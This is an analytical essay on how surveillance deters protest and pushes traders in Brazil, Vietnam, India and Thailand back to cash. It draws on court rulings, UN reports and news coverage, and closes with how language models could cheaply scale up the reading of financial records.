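Individual cases show more clearly how cameras lead to a penalty. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) sets out one almost day by day.

1. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner that said so.
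2. By the next day, the metro's anti-extremism police had found pictures of him on a public channel of the messaging service Telegram. They saved screenshots.
3. Within two days they had his name and address, although nothing in the pictures identified him.
4. They collected recordings from metro stations, watched them and printed images of him.
5. On 30 August they went to his home at about 10 am and found him out. Police arrested him in a metro station an hour later. He said they told him that face-recognition cameras had picked him out.
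6. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. One person may protest in Russia without notifying the authorities, but not with a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the judge decided that a cardboard figure with a prop was one.

In this case, face recognition probably helped officers identify a stranger and find him in a city of millions, which would once have taken detectives weeks. Officers still did the rest by hand, which was a great deal of work for a small fine. They even requested footage from 22 cameras at another station after they had arrested him.

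Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that they had from the speed of the identification and the government's failure to deny it. The judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 plus costs.

The court declined to decide whether police may use face recognition in general. It wrote that using the technology against peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect", which describes a risk rather than a measured effect. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, a commentary on the case, Cocito (2024) reads the judgment as allowing such use only under detailed rules and with safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

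The ruling also came too late to restrain Moscow. The Russian government had stopped answering the court in March 2022, and the court could consider only events before 16 September of that year. Meanwhile, the city had gone from about 3,000 face-recognition cameras in 2017 to more than 220,000 in 2022. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after the metro's system identified them. Many past protesters also told reporters that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, ahead of any planned protest.

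### Headscarves in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair. After Jina Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022, protests spread across the country, and for many women going bareheaded became a form of protest. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes the state's response. Iran did not allow the mission's investigators into the country. They relied on interviews, documents and a copy of an official phone app called Nazer.

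The app needs very little AI. A police officer or approved member of the public sees a bareheaded woman in a car and enters the place, time and licence plate. The app marks the car in an online system and alerts the police. The registered owner immediately gets a text message warning that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores it. In September 2024 an update extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport. A licence plate identifies a car's owner, not its passengers, so a taxi driver or a husband may receive the warning and pressure the woman himself.

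In April 2024 the Iranian authorities flew drones over Tehran and southern Iran to look for women not wearing the hijab, and reportedly installed face recognition at the gate of a university in Tehran. Courts accepted "pictures submitted by the police" as evidence. They fined most of the women they convicted but sentenced some to flogging, and at least one woman lost her bank account. Police arrested at least 618 women in 2024 under a nationwide enforcement plan, according to a human rights organisation that the mission considered credible. Parliament had passed a harsher law, with prison terms of up to ten years, but Iran's security council suspended it in December 2024.

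By 2026, Iran's headscarf rule was failing in many places. *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* (Kaviani) reported that the patrols had largely vanished and uncovered hair had become common, though the law remained and the change was uneven. In August, during the war with the United States and Israel, *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026) described a renewed dispute over whether and how to enforce the rule. In September, AP's *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026) reported that the government was holding back under the strain of war and a weak economy.

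The hesitation may not last. Iran has set up a "moral security" court in Tehran, and morality police have reappeared on the streets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*. The newspaper's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance* reports that the head of the judiciary has demanded a crackdown.

Iran could detect uncovered women but had difficulty deterring them, probably partly because there were so many. Suppose police in a city can impound 200 cars a day and cameras detect every bareheaded driver. If 1,000 drivers go bareheaded, each has a 20 per cent chance of losing her car that day, but if 100,000 do, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. Police can send text messages to all of them, but the messages frighten people less once everyone knows somebody who ignored one. Other women also see the uncovered heads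 and can tell that joining in has become safer, as in Kuran's threshold model.

### Measuring silence

A person's decision not to speak is harder to observe than a woman's decision to go bareheaded once she is no longer afraid. Researchers therefore look for signs of chilling effects in other behavior, such as what people read.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures showed millions of people how much of the internet the US National Security Agency could monitor. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, a method called interrupted time series analysis. Views had been rising, but they dropped suddenly after June 2013 and then tended downwards.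 Groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern.

The timing supports Penney's explanation, though interest in terrorism might have faded for other reasons, and some readers may have found the same information on another site. Looking up a terrorist group is also quite different from criticising a government. The study is most useful for separating surveillance from people's awareness of it, because the agency had already been collecting data for years when the public learned of it in June 2013. Surveillance can make people cautious only once they suspect it, and even a false rumour of it can have that effect.

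For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), Daragh Murray and co-authors interviewed activists and others at risk of surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Interviewees described watching what they said, changing how they communicated and becoming wary of whom they met. Murray and co-authors concluded that surveillance can seriously weaken people's ability to organise a political opposition.

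These interviews show how fear works but not how common it is. People who gave up politics altogether were less likely to be on any researcher's list, so the interviews may leave out those most affected. The people interviewed had reason to fear informers and police violence as well as intercepted calls, and they can't easily say how much of their caution comes from each.

Even complete records of what people write would not show some self-censorship. A columnist who used to criticise the police and now writes about road repairs publishes just as many columns. To identify the self-censorship, a researcher would have to know what the columnist would have written otherwise, and after a few years the columnist may not be sure either.

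### Crowds that cameras did not prevent

Iran's surveillance did not prevent mass protests. They began on 28 December 2025 over the economy and soon reached all 31 provinces, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). By 8 January millions of people were on the streets. The state then relied on much older methods than surveillance, and security forces fired on crowds. An official body put the dead at 3,117, while a human rights organisation estimated more than 7,000. Another estimate put arrests at over 50,000 by mid-February. Surveillance may have helped the police find some of those people after the protests, but the mission does not say how many.

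The government shut down the internet, mobile phones and landlines the same evening. This kept protesters from contacting each other and hid the killings, but it presumably also deprived the authorities of much of the information they usually get from people's phones. The government would have had less reason to shut down the network if it had trusted its monitoring to contain the protests.

China also had protests after the period that Beraja and colleagues studied. In November 2022, crowds in several cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns, and some held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. In Hong Kong in 2019, many protesters wore masks and paid cash for single metro tickets so that their travel cards would not record the journey. The city's government banned masks at protests that October.

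Such precautions work only while officials tolerate them, and evading surveillance can be more dangerous than being watched. In October 2025, Iran made it a crime to own an unlicensed satellite internet terminal, such as one that connects to Starlink, and a court can impose the death penalty if it considers the owner an "enemy agent". Police in Xinjiang detained Uyghurs for switching off their phones.

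Records can also expose officials. The commander of Iran's special police forces said in January 2026 that his officers "did not use any firearms against the protestors". Witnesses told the mission otherwise, and videos verified by human rights organisations showed security forces shooting at fleeing crowds. Other footage showed families searching among what appeared to be hundreds of body bags at a morgue south of Tehran. Iran kept investigators out of the country, so without phone cameras they would have had far less evidence to contradict him.

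Making such a record is risky. In 2024, Roshnak Alishah posted a video of herself, without a headscarf, confronting a motorcyclist who had assaulted her. The UN Human Rights Council reports that the authorities arrested her and that she received 14 lashes for "disturbing public chastity". Iran's 2025 law also made it a crime to share images with foreign media. In Moscow, the police found Glukhin through the Telegram pictures that his supporters needed to spread his message.

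### Before anyone protests

Large crowds can give protesters some safety, but somebody usually has to organise a small meeting first, and the people at it lack that protection. If police learn from phone data that three people met in a flat, they can question all three with little effort. Counts of protests don't measure this harm, because when people are too frightened to meet, there is no protest for newspapers to report.

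A little extra caution at each stage of organising a protest can make it much less likely to happen. Suppose a protest depends on eight private conversations, such as asking a friend to help, finding a printer and persuading a union branch. If each goes ahead nine times in ten, all eight happen 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If fear lowers the chance to eight in ten, all eight happen only 17 per cent of the time. That change in people's willingness to talk might barely show up in a survey, but it would prevent more than half of the protests. Real protests are less fragile than this because organisers can look for another printer when one refuses, but every extra person they ask might be an informer.

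Police can also pressure people long before they organise anything. After Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, the Iranian authorities cut off the SIM cards of journalists and human rights defenders who had criticised the government online. The UN Human Rights Council found that the authorities acted without court orders or formal charges. People who lost their SIM cards lost access to calls, banking and other services. To get the cards back, they had to delete posts, publish material supporting the government or close their accounts. Friends who saw praise for the government could not know it was insincere, so the pressure produced what Kuran called preference falsification as well as silence.

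Mourning can bring people together when political meetings are impossible, and Iranian security forces have suppressed it. In September 2024 they arrested dead protesters' relatives on their way to memorial services and, for the second year, stopped Amini's family from commemorating her.

### The same tools in democracies

Sania and colleagues compared how officials justified, bought, tested and supervised six AI systems in countries including the United States and China. They found several of the same weaknesses under very different governments. In their view, the danger depends less on how advanced a system is than on decisions about which databases to connect and who oversees the people using it.

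One American example is a network of licence-plate cameras that the company Flock Safety runs in more than 6,000 cities. Police have to state a reason for each search, but journalists found that many entries were too vague to audit. Businesses and residents' associations own much of the data, and informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans that scan the faces of passers-by for suspects. Sania and colleagues report that operators have wide discretion and that the rules are a patchwork of recommendations. This appears to conflict with the European Court of Human Rights' Glukhin judgment, which matters more in Britain than in Russia because Britain is still under the court's jurisdiction.

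Police could use a van that scans for robbery suspects to find protesters if somebody added the protesters' faces to the list, but that possibility is not evidence that they have done so. The comparison covers only six systems, too few to generalise from, and relies on public sources in English. The researchers also searched for features that enable repression and left those that prevent it for later work, so their study cannot show how well elections, courts and newspapers protect protesters in London or Chicago.

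Amsterdam tested an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud and found in early tests that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The city dropped it after a trial in which it did worse than the existing process. Officials could defend that decision because they had measured the results. Police searches of camera data are harder to check this way unless the log is detailed enough for an auditor to tell a search for a stolen car from a search for every car parked near a rally.

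## Small traders return to cash in Brazil, Vietnam, India and Thailand

Traders who worry about their payment records can ask customers for cash, whereas protesters cannot easily hide their faces from cameras. In 2025, traders asked for cash because they were alarmed by a reporting rule in Brazil, tax notices in the Indian state of Karnataka and frozen bank accounts in Thailand. In Vietnam that year, many traders alarmed by linked cash registers closed their stalls. The measures did not apply to many of the traders who reacted.

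### Brazil's rumoured tax on Pix

Pix is an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020. People pay by phone, often by scanning a QR code, and transfers are free for individuals. In September 2024 the federal tax authority, Receita Federal, published a rule on what banks and payment companies had to report to it, effective 1 January 2025. Its question-and-answer page, *e-Financeira e movimentações via PIX, contas e cartões de crédito* (2025), explains that the rule required digital payment companies to report on their customers' accounts, as traditional banks had long done. The rule also raised the monthly amount that triggered a report from 2,000 to 5,000 reais for a person and from 6,000 to 15,000 for a company.

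Each report gave only the total that had entered and left an account, without the date or purpose of each payment or whether the money had moved by Pix. Under the new rule, the tax authority would know less than before about a street vendor who took 4,000 reais a month and had an account at a large bank. It might have learned more about a vendor who took 6,000 through a digital payment company, although the finance minister, Fernando Haddad, said that such companies had already been reporting voluntarily. According to the same questions and answers, state governments had been monitoring Pix in much greater detail since the previous year.

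Few Brazilians heard about the rule in those terms. Souto and Correia (2025), in *Notícias falsas provocam recuo do governo sobre Pix*, give a day-by-day account of the rumours. People shared messages claiming that the government would tax Pix payments, or charge 27.5 per cent income tax to anyone who moved more than 5,000 reais. On 9 January a video circulated in which Haddad, his voice altered with AI, seemed to promise taxes on pet dogs and prenatal care. By the next day some shopkeepers were refusing Pix, and others were splitting their takings between different people's taxpayer numbers. Fraudsters sent bills for the non-existent tax.

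President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva published a video of himself making a Pix payment to show that it cost nothing extra. A video by an opposition congressman, Nikolas Ferreira, reached a far larger audience, with more than 310 million views according to *How Disinformation Is Undermining Trust In Brazil’s Most Used Digital Public Infrastructure* (Luciano and Fleck, 2025). Ferreira acknowledged that the rule did not tax Pix but said he did not doubt that a tax could come later. The government repealed the rule on 15 January.

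The tax rumour was false, but the fear of being monitored had some basis, because the authority did intend to compare account totals with people's tax returns. In a survey of 1,200 Brazilians cited by Luciano and Fleck, about 67 per cent believed the government would charge for Pix payments, and 45 per cent did not know that it had repealed the rule. Traders can lose digital sales without choosing to. A peanut vendor said daily Pix takings had fallen from up to 800 reais to 150 because customers were afraid to use it.

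### How much of the fall was seasonal

Brazilians made 1.25 billion Pix payments between 4 and 10 January, 10.9 per cent fewer than on the same days of December. Congresso em Foco (2025) called this the largest fall since Pix began. According to Business Moment (2025), the newspaper O Globo compiled the figure from central bank data on payments between different institutions. The central bank denied that the rumours had caused the fall and attributed it to the time of year.

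Some of the drop was certainly seasonal. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório Anual do SPI*, the annual report on the system that settles these payments, explains that traffic regularly drops in January because December is unusually busy. Employees receive an extra month's salary then and spend money on the holidays.

Earlier Januaries give a rough idea of the size of a normal drop. The previous largest January fall was 7.5 per cent, in 2022, according to the Brazilian news site Tudo Em Dia (2025). A fall of that size in 2025 would have left about 1.30 billion payments, and the actual number was nearly 4 per cent lower.

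The comparison may still exaggerate the effect of the rumours. The central bank's figures imply that Pix was growing by almost 6 per cent a month in 2022, which would have offset much of the seasonal drop. By early 2025 it was growing by only about 2 per cent a month. Adjusting for this slowdown gives an expected fall of about 11 per cent (0.925 ÷ 1.059 × 1.02 ≈ 0.89), which would account for the whole drop without the rumours. But Pix was also growing fairly slowly in January 2024, and it fell by no more than 7.5 per cent that month.

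Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most of the seasonal pattern. Payments in December 2024 were 36 per cent higher than in December 2023. In early January 2025 they were 30 per cent above January 2024, according to the central bank. Year-on-year growth then slowed by an average of about one percentage point a month over the rest of 2025, so 35 per cent would have been normal for January. This again suggests a shortfall of nearly 4 per cent (1.30 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.96).

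Most of the fall was therefore probably seasonal, and the rumours may have reduced payments by a few per cent. The central bank was right about the season but too quick to rule out any other cause. Souto and Correia report a fall of 15 per cent over the first two weeks of January, so the effect may have grown in the second week, but this is hard to confirm without the same figure for earlier years.

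A peanut vendor could have had a disastrous fortnight even if the national effect was small, because the national total also includes rent, wages and transfers between friends. The national retreat from Pix did not last. In December 2025 Brazilians made 7.10 billion Pix payments between institutions, 24 per cent more than a year earlier. Pix accounted for 54.7 per cent of all payment transactions in the second half of that year, according to Monitor do Mercado.

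The government also restored most of its rule. On 28 August 2025 police raided a money-laundering network linked to the criminal organisation Primeiro Comando da Capital. Correio Braziliense's *Receita Federal enquadra fintechs* (2025) reports that the tax authority published a new rule the next day, which required digital payment companies to supply the same information as banks. This time the government presented the rule as a measure against organised crime. According to *Brazil Refutes Pix 'Monitoring' Narrative as Lawmakers Move to Probe Nikolas Ferreira*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, the rule applies to totals above 2,000 reais for people and 6,000 for companies, the old, lower limits. If so, the panic left small traders more exposed to monitoring than they would have been under the rule they had feared.

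The rumours have returned too. In January 2026 the tax authority denied that the new rule was a way to tax Pix (RegFollower, 2026). In November, *Boato sobre taxa do Pix em 2027 volta a circular* (Yuge, 2026) corrected a claim that a Pix tax would begin in 2027.

### Cash registers and closed stalls in Vietnam

Vietnam's reform changed small traders' tax obligations. For decades, most had paid a lump-sum tax. This is a form of presumptive tax, which charges a small business a fixed or estimated amount without requiring detailed accounts. Local officials often settled the estimate by talking to the owner. DW's *Is Vietnam going too far with its tax revolution?* (2025) reports that around 2 million household businesses and entrepreneurs paid tax this way at the beginning of 2025, while only about 6,000 declared their actual revenue.

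From 1 June 2025, Vietnam's Decree 70 required household businesses with yearly revenue above 1 billion dong (about $38,300) to issue electronic invoices from cash registers connected to the tax office. In Hanoi, the decree covered nearly 5,000 of the more than 311,000 businesses and traders that the city's tax office supervised, according to The Hanoi Times' *Hanoi household businesses support e-invoice shift* (2025). About 4,500 more registered voluntarily.

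Many other businesses closed. More than 2,900 household businesses in Hanoi suspended trading in May and June, and DW cites a Radio Free Asia report that 80 per cent of shops in Nghe An province's largest market had closed in recent months. Nguyen Minh Tien, a deputy director of Hanoi's tax office, said the decree covered only 263 of the suspended businesses. He attributed many of the suspensions to owners' worries about inspections for counterfeit goods.

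His figures are less reassuring as shares of each group. The 263 were about 5 per cent of the businesses that the decree covered, while the other 2,700 or so were about 0.9 per cent of the rest. Businesses that had to use the new registers were therefore nearly six times as likely to suspend trading. This makes the decree hard to dismiss as a cause but does not prove that the registers were the reason, since inspectors looking for counterfeits may also have concentrated on larger shops.

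The two explanations also overlap. Nguyen Thi Hanh, who sells in Hanoi's Dong Xuan Market, told The Hanoi Times that e-invoices were convenient but that she had bought stock from other individual sellers without receipts. A cash register would record her sales and prompt questions about where she got the goods. Without purchase invoices, she could not easily prove they were genuine. An honest seller and a dealer in counterfeits might therefore both close for the same week and hope the inspectors would lose interest.

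Other owners feared that the tax office would compare their new invoices with the revenue estimates behind their lump-sum tax and demand unpaid tax from past years. Officials said any adjustment would apply only from the time revenue changed, but shopkeepers who had agreed a low estimate with a local official had little reason to risk relying on that promise.

The lump-sum tax ended on 1 January 2026, and every household business now has to declare its revenue. Six months later Hanoi's tax department announced that declared revenue had risen by 75 per cent among households above the 1 billion dong threshold, according to Viet Nam News' *Hà Nội reports 75% rise in declared revenue after household tax reform* (2026). Declared revenue can rise without any increase in sales, so the figure does not mean that these shops were selling 75 per cent more. If officials had estimated a shop's yearly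 revenue at 1.2 billion dong when it was really selling 2.1 billion, its declared revenue would rise by 75 per cent as soon as it reported the true amount.

The figure also doesn't cover smaller households, and it comes from the department responsible for the reform. Part of the increase may come from counting more shops, if the group grew because shops with revenue estimated below the threshold turned out to be above it. The figure leaves out owners who closed unless the department compared the same shops in both years.

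Household businesses do not appear to have disappeared from Hanoi's tax records on a large scale. The tax department counted 330,120 of them in June 2026, up from an earlier total of 311,000 that may have used a different definition. In the first half of 2026, 1,151 household businesses became companies, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. The government wanted this kind of formalisation, but only about one household business in 290 took that step.

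Complaints about the cost have continued. In May 2026 the Institute of Resources and Environmental Economics asked the prime minister to consider restoring the lump-sum tax for households with revenue below 5 billion dong (about $190,000). A deputy prime minister passed the proposal to the finance ministry, according to Viet Nam News' *Tax overhaul prompts call for simpler compliance for household businesses* (2026). Nguyễn Văn Được, a tax lawyer, preferred to keep the new system and raise its thresholds. He also suggested reducing paperwork for businesses that take all their payments by bank transfer. They could issue one combined invoice a day, since the tax office can already see the money.

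In October 2026 Vietnam's national tax authority was still reviewing what the new system cost retailers and household businesses, including invoicing software and staff time. Viet Nam News' *Tax authority reviews compliance costs for retailers switching to tax declarations* (2026) describes plans to reduce unnecessary costs but no decision to bring back the old tax.

### Tax notices in Karnataka

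Vietnam's tax office asked traders to produce new records, whereas Karnataka's used existing records from the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the system behind most of India's QR code payments. A business has to register for the Goods and Services Tax (GST) once its yearly turnover reaches 40 lakh (4 million) rupees for goods or 20 lakh (2 million) rupees for services.

The state's tax department looked for unregistered traders whose UPI receipts exceeded the thresholds and sent them notices. It had issued nearly 6,000 by 23 July 2025, according to The Week's *GST notices based on UPI transaction*. Some relied on payments from 2021–22, so a vendor might have to explain sales from more than three years earlier.

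Meera Suresh Pandit, a senior official in the department, said that the notices were not final demands. A trader could reply that her goods were exempt or that she had been below the threshold, and the department would drop the case if it found the reply convincing. If she did not answer, it would send three reminders and, if necessary, visit her. Pandit also acknowledged that the department did not know whether the turnover it had found was taxable; the trader had to prove that it was not.

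Sajjanraj Mehta, who campaigns for traders, accepted that the department could legally use the data but objected to how it had done so. Many traders had received business and personal money in the same account and had not known the department would treat all of it as turnover. He also thought the department should have separated out sellers of exempt goods, such as fruit and vegetables, before it sent anything.

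On 23 July the state's chief minister, Siddaramaiah, promised traders' leaders that the state would not collect old arrears from traders who now registered, and the leaders called off a strike planned for 25 July. The state gave up possible revenue, but registration would let it tax the same traders in future.

### What a notice could cost

The size of a demand depended heavily on how the department treated a trader's receipts. Suppose an unregistered shopkeeper received 50 lakh rupees in a year, all from selling goods, and spent 45 lakh on stock. Her profit was 5 lakh, or 10 per cent of sales. India taxed most goods in 2021–22 at 5, 12, 18 or 28 per cent and exempted some, including fresh fruit and vegetables. Registered small traders could choose the composition scheme, which charged them 1 per cent of turnover but did not let them deduct the tax on their purchases.

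| How the tax applies | Tax (rupees) | Share of her earnings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt goods | 0 | 0 |
| 1% small-trader scheme | 50,000 | 10 |
| 18%, after deducting tax paid on stock | About 76,000 | 15 |
| 5% of all receipts | 250,000 | 50 |
| 18% of all receipts | 900,000 | 180 |

The third row assumes that her prices included GST and that she had invoices from registered suppliers for all her stock. GST is a value-added tax, so it should fall mainly on her margin. Charging 18 per cent on all her receipts would take nearly twice her earnings, before any interest or penalty. She could not choose the 1 per cent scheme for a past year, because a trader generally had to be registered and opt for it in advance.

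A demand could also be wrong from the start. If 12 lakh of the 50 lakh came from relatives repaying loans or sharing household bills, her sales were only 38 lakh and she did not have to register. The notice would be a false positive even though the bank's record was accurate. To correct it, she would have to sort through thousands of payments and remember what each was for.

### "No UPI, only cash"

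In July 2025, Singh reported in *Cash makes a comeback in Bengaluru as vendors ditch UPI* that signs with those words had appeared on stalls and shops in Bengaluru, the state capital. One roadside shopkeeper, Shankar, had stopped accepting UPI because he could not take more stress about tax. He took about 3,000 rupees a day, which would come to about 11 lakh rupees a year even if he opened every day. That is little more than a quarter of the threshold for goods, so he did not have to register.

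A member of the city's federation of street vendors' associations told reporters that, besides the tax itself, vendors feared harassment by tax officials and eviction by the city. Tax officials have no power over who may sell on a pavement, but a vendor who relies on the city's tolerance may reasonably wonder what will happen once the tax office knows her name and takings.

The evidence for a return to cash in Karnataka consists mainly of signs, interviews and the impressions of traders' representatives. It shows that vendors went back to cash but not how many. Mehta saw this mostly in markets and grocery shops in Bengaluru and Mysuru, and said that digital payment remained strong in urban areas where customers were used to it. The Week's *GST enforcement should be balanced with sensitivity* (2025) reports a warning from the State Bank of India's research department that aggressive use of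 UPI data could push small businesses back into the cash economy. The warning was a forecast, and the bank did not measure how many businesses had already gone back.

Going back to cash also gave limited protection. A trader who took down her QR code in July 2025 could keep her future sales off the record, but her 2021–22 sales were already on it. The law counts cash sales towards the threshold, so switching to cash did not reduce her tax liability, though it made it harder to assess.

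### Frozen accounts in Thailand

Thai vendors had a different reason to avoid bank transfers. In September 2025, banks and police were freezing accounts in a campaign against online fraud. Fraudsters often move stolen money through other people's accounts, known as "mule" accounts, to make it harder to trace. The authorities therefore froze every account the money had passed through, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025).

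Daranee Saejoo of Thailand's central bank said victims took about 20 hours on average to realise what had happened and report it. By then the fraudsters had moved the money on and spent some of it. If one of them used it to buy lunch, the cook's account became part of the money trail.

Street vendors are especially exposed to this method because they receive many small payments from strangers. Suppose one payment in 10,000 contains money from a fraud. A salaried worker who receives 20 transfers a month has about a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving some of it. A noodle seller with 200 customers a day receives 6,000 payments a month, so her chance is about 45 per cent (1 − 0.9999^6000), even if nothing about her looks suspicious. These numbers are invented, but the difference would remain large at any plausible rate of fraud.

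A freeze also does more immediate harm than a tax notice. A vendor who receives a notice can keep selling while she disputes it, but one whose account is frozen may be unable to buy the next morning's ingredients. Over a weekend in mid-September, complaints from shop owners, vendors and workers spread across social media, and people queued at cash machines. A pork satay seller in Nakhon Ratchasima and a chicken rice shop in Chanthaburi put up signs refusing transfers.

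Within days, the central bank promised a decision on appeals within two hours, with three review sessions a day. Banks had previously been allowed 72 hours or even seven days to deal with a frozen account. Officials also promised new criteria by the end of September to distinguish fraudsters' accounts from those of people who had sold them something. Faster appeals shorten the time a vendor's account is wrongly frozen, but they do not prevent the freeze, and they help only vendors who know how to appeal.

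### Simple rules and wide reactions

None of the four measures needed AI to select people, because ordinary database software could do it. Three compared an amount of money with a threshold, and Thailand's followed transfers from one account to the next.

| Place | Data | Who came under scrutiny | Traders' response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Monthly account totals | People above R$5,000 and companies above R$15,000 a month | Some refused Pix | Repeal in January 2025, new rule for digital payment companies in August |
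| Vietnam | Sales from linked cash registers | Households with yearly revenue above 1 billion dong | Some closed | Lump-sum tax ended in January 2026, costs under review in October |
| Karnataka | UPI receipts | Unregistered traders above 20 or 40 lakh rupees a year | Some refused UPI | Promise to waive arrears for traders who registered |
| Thailand | Transfers between accounts | Anyone who had received money from a suspected fraud | Some refused transfers | Faster appeals and a promise of new criteria |

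In the Brazilian episode, Souto and Correia describe the use of AI in the fake video of the finance minister, but not in the tax authority's systems. The video helped to frighten people about a rule that did not require AI.

In Brazil, Vietnam and Karnataka, fear spread well beyond the people the rules covered. Shankar was far below the GST threshold, and the decree on cash registers did not apply to most of the Hanoi businesses that closed. Brazilian customers who didn't run a business also stopped using Pix. Traders rarely know exactly what a tax office can see, so they react to what they have heard, much as Wikipedia readers seem to have done after Snowden's disclosures. Thai vendors were right about one risk, because anyone who accepted transfers could lose access to an account.

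Brazil repealed its rule two weeks after it took effect, and officials in Karnataka and Thailand made concessions within days of the public complaints. Vietnam, where organised protest is much harder, kept to its timetable and began to discuss the costs afterwards. Signs refusing transfers made the protest visible to customers, but four cases cannot show that traders' refusal to take digital payment caused the concessions, since opposition politicians, strike threats and social media also put pressure on the governments.

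### Traders who could not go back to cash

Market vendors in Surin, in north-eastern Thailand, kept accepting QR payments during the freezes even though they worried about their accounts. Most of their customers no longer carried cash, Khaosod English reports, so vendors who refused transfers would have lost most of their trade.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *How Is Pix Powering Open Finance in Brazil?* describes a survey that found that 97 per cent of small businesses used Pix and that it brought in nearly 90 per cent of their non-cash revenue. In the state of Amazonas, customers made about 56 Pix payments each in October 2025, according to FGV Cemif's *5 Anos do Pix* (2025).

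Cards are a poor substitute for Pix. *Financial Technologies, Labor Markets, and Wage Inequality* (2026) reports that merchants pay an average fee of 2.2 per cent on credit card payments and 0.22 per cent on Pix. Card fees are higher for smaller firms. Card payments also leave records, so a trader who switched to them would pay more without becoming less visible.

Even people who work for a few regular clients cannot always choose how they are paid. Most of the domestic workers interviewed for *When Technologies Are Not Enough* (2025) preferred cash because they trusted it and could spend it at once. Some still took online payments because their clients wanted to pay that way. A few also found the records useful, because clients who pay in cash sometimes forget whether they have paid, and a transfer record can settle the dispute.

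Whether a vendor can afford to refuse digital payment depends on how many of her customers would walk away. Suppose she sells 60 a day by phone and keeps 30 per cent of her sales as profit, or 18. A fraction *c* of her phone customers carry no cash, so refusing phones costs her 18*c* a day in lost profit. If the state taxes her recorded sales at a rate *t*, refusing phones also saves her 60*t* in tax. She gains by going back to cash only if:

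60*t* > 18*c*, or *t* > 0.3*c*

| Phone customers who carry no cash | Tax rate above which she refuses phones |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3% |
| 5 in 10 | 15% |
| 8 in 10 | 24% |

A 1 per cent charge, as in India's small-trader scheme, would not make her stop taking phone payments in any of these cases. An 18 per cent charge on her receipts would make her stop while most of her customers still carry cash, but not once eight in ten no longer carry it. She would then keep taking phone payments and lose more than half of the profit on them. If the rate rose above 30 per cent, she would lose money on each phone sale and would have to raise her prices, refuse phone payments and lose most of the customers who don't carry cash, or close.

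The example assumes that she declares none of her cash sales and that the tax office never finds them. It also leaves out the fear of losing everything at once, which can make a vendor refuse transfers even when the average cost of accepting them is small. Still, it explains why some traders removed their QR codes and others kept them under the same threat. It also suggests that returning to cash was easier in 2025 than it will be in a few years. As customers stop carrying banknotes, fewer traders will be able to protect themselves from a badly designed rule by refusing digital payment, and governments will get less warning that a rule is driving people away.

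Traders who cannot give up digital payments may try to be less visible. Interviewees in Nigeria and Tanzania who associated government-linked payment systems with surveillance became more selective about when they used them, according to *A Cross-Country Evaluation of Sentiment Toward Digital Payment Systems in Africa* (2026), though only about ten people raised the point. A vendor might take phone payments for small purchases and ask for cash for large ones. Most of the Pix revenue in the Innovations for Poverty Action survey went through owners' personal accounts. This makes sales harder to tell from family transfers, but it also makes tax officials more likely to count those transfers as sales, as Karnataka's tax department did.

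The Brazilian shopkeepers who split their takings between taxpayer numbers found another partial escape. If a trader receives 8,000 reais a month and sends half of it through her brother's account, both accounts stay below a threshold of 5,000. But her brother then has a record of income he never earned, which he may have to explain if he applies for a means-tested benefit.

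## What language models add to monitoring

A Brazilian trader might hide half her takings in her brother's account. An official who read both their statements might notice that the brother receives money every market day and sends it back to her that evening. Until recently, no tax office could afford to read millions of statements that closely, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it cheaply.

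### Reading, matching and writing up

Older software could add up a vendor's receipts or find exact copies of forbidden files, as the police app in Urumqi did, but it could not tell what a message meant. A search for "prayer meeting" misses an invitation to "come to Auntie's on Friday and bring the book". Earlier machine-learning programs could sort messages by meaning, but somebody usually had to label thousands of examples first. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites research showing that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could sort text accurately enough for many practical purposes after seeing only a few examples. Newer models can also work with speech, photographs and scanned documents.

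Language models can also help to match records that share no identity number. A fruit vendor may be listed as Meena Devi at her bank, M. Devi in city records and Meena Fruits on a delivery app. Programs that compare spellings and birth dates have existed for decades, but a language model can also use loose clues, such as an address given as "opposite the temple". Relying on such clues finds more true matches but also produces more false ones. If six women called M. Devi sell fruit in the same district, the model may combine two women's takings and wrongly report a single trader with income above the tax threshold.

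The third task is writing up a case. A model can list the suspicious payments, cite the rule and draft a letter to the trader in her own language. But a fluent letter may make a weak case look stronger to her and to the official who signs it.

Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to read one trader's file. Reading ten million files would take 3.3 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,000 officials. If a model could read each file for 2 cents, it could read them all for $200,000. These figures are invented, but even at ten times the price, an office that now reads a few thousand files a year could afford to have a model read all ten million.

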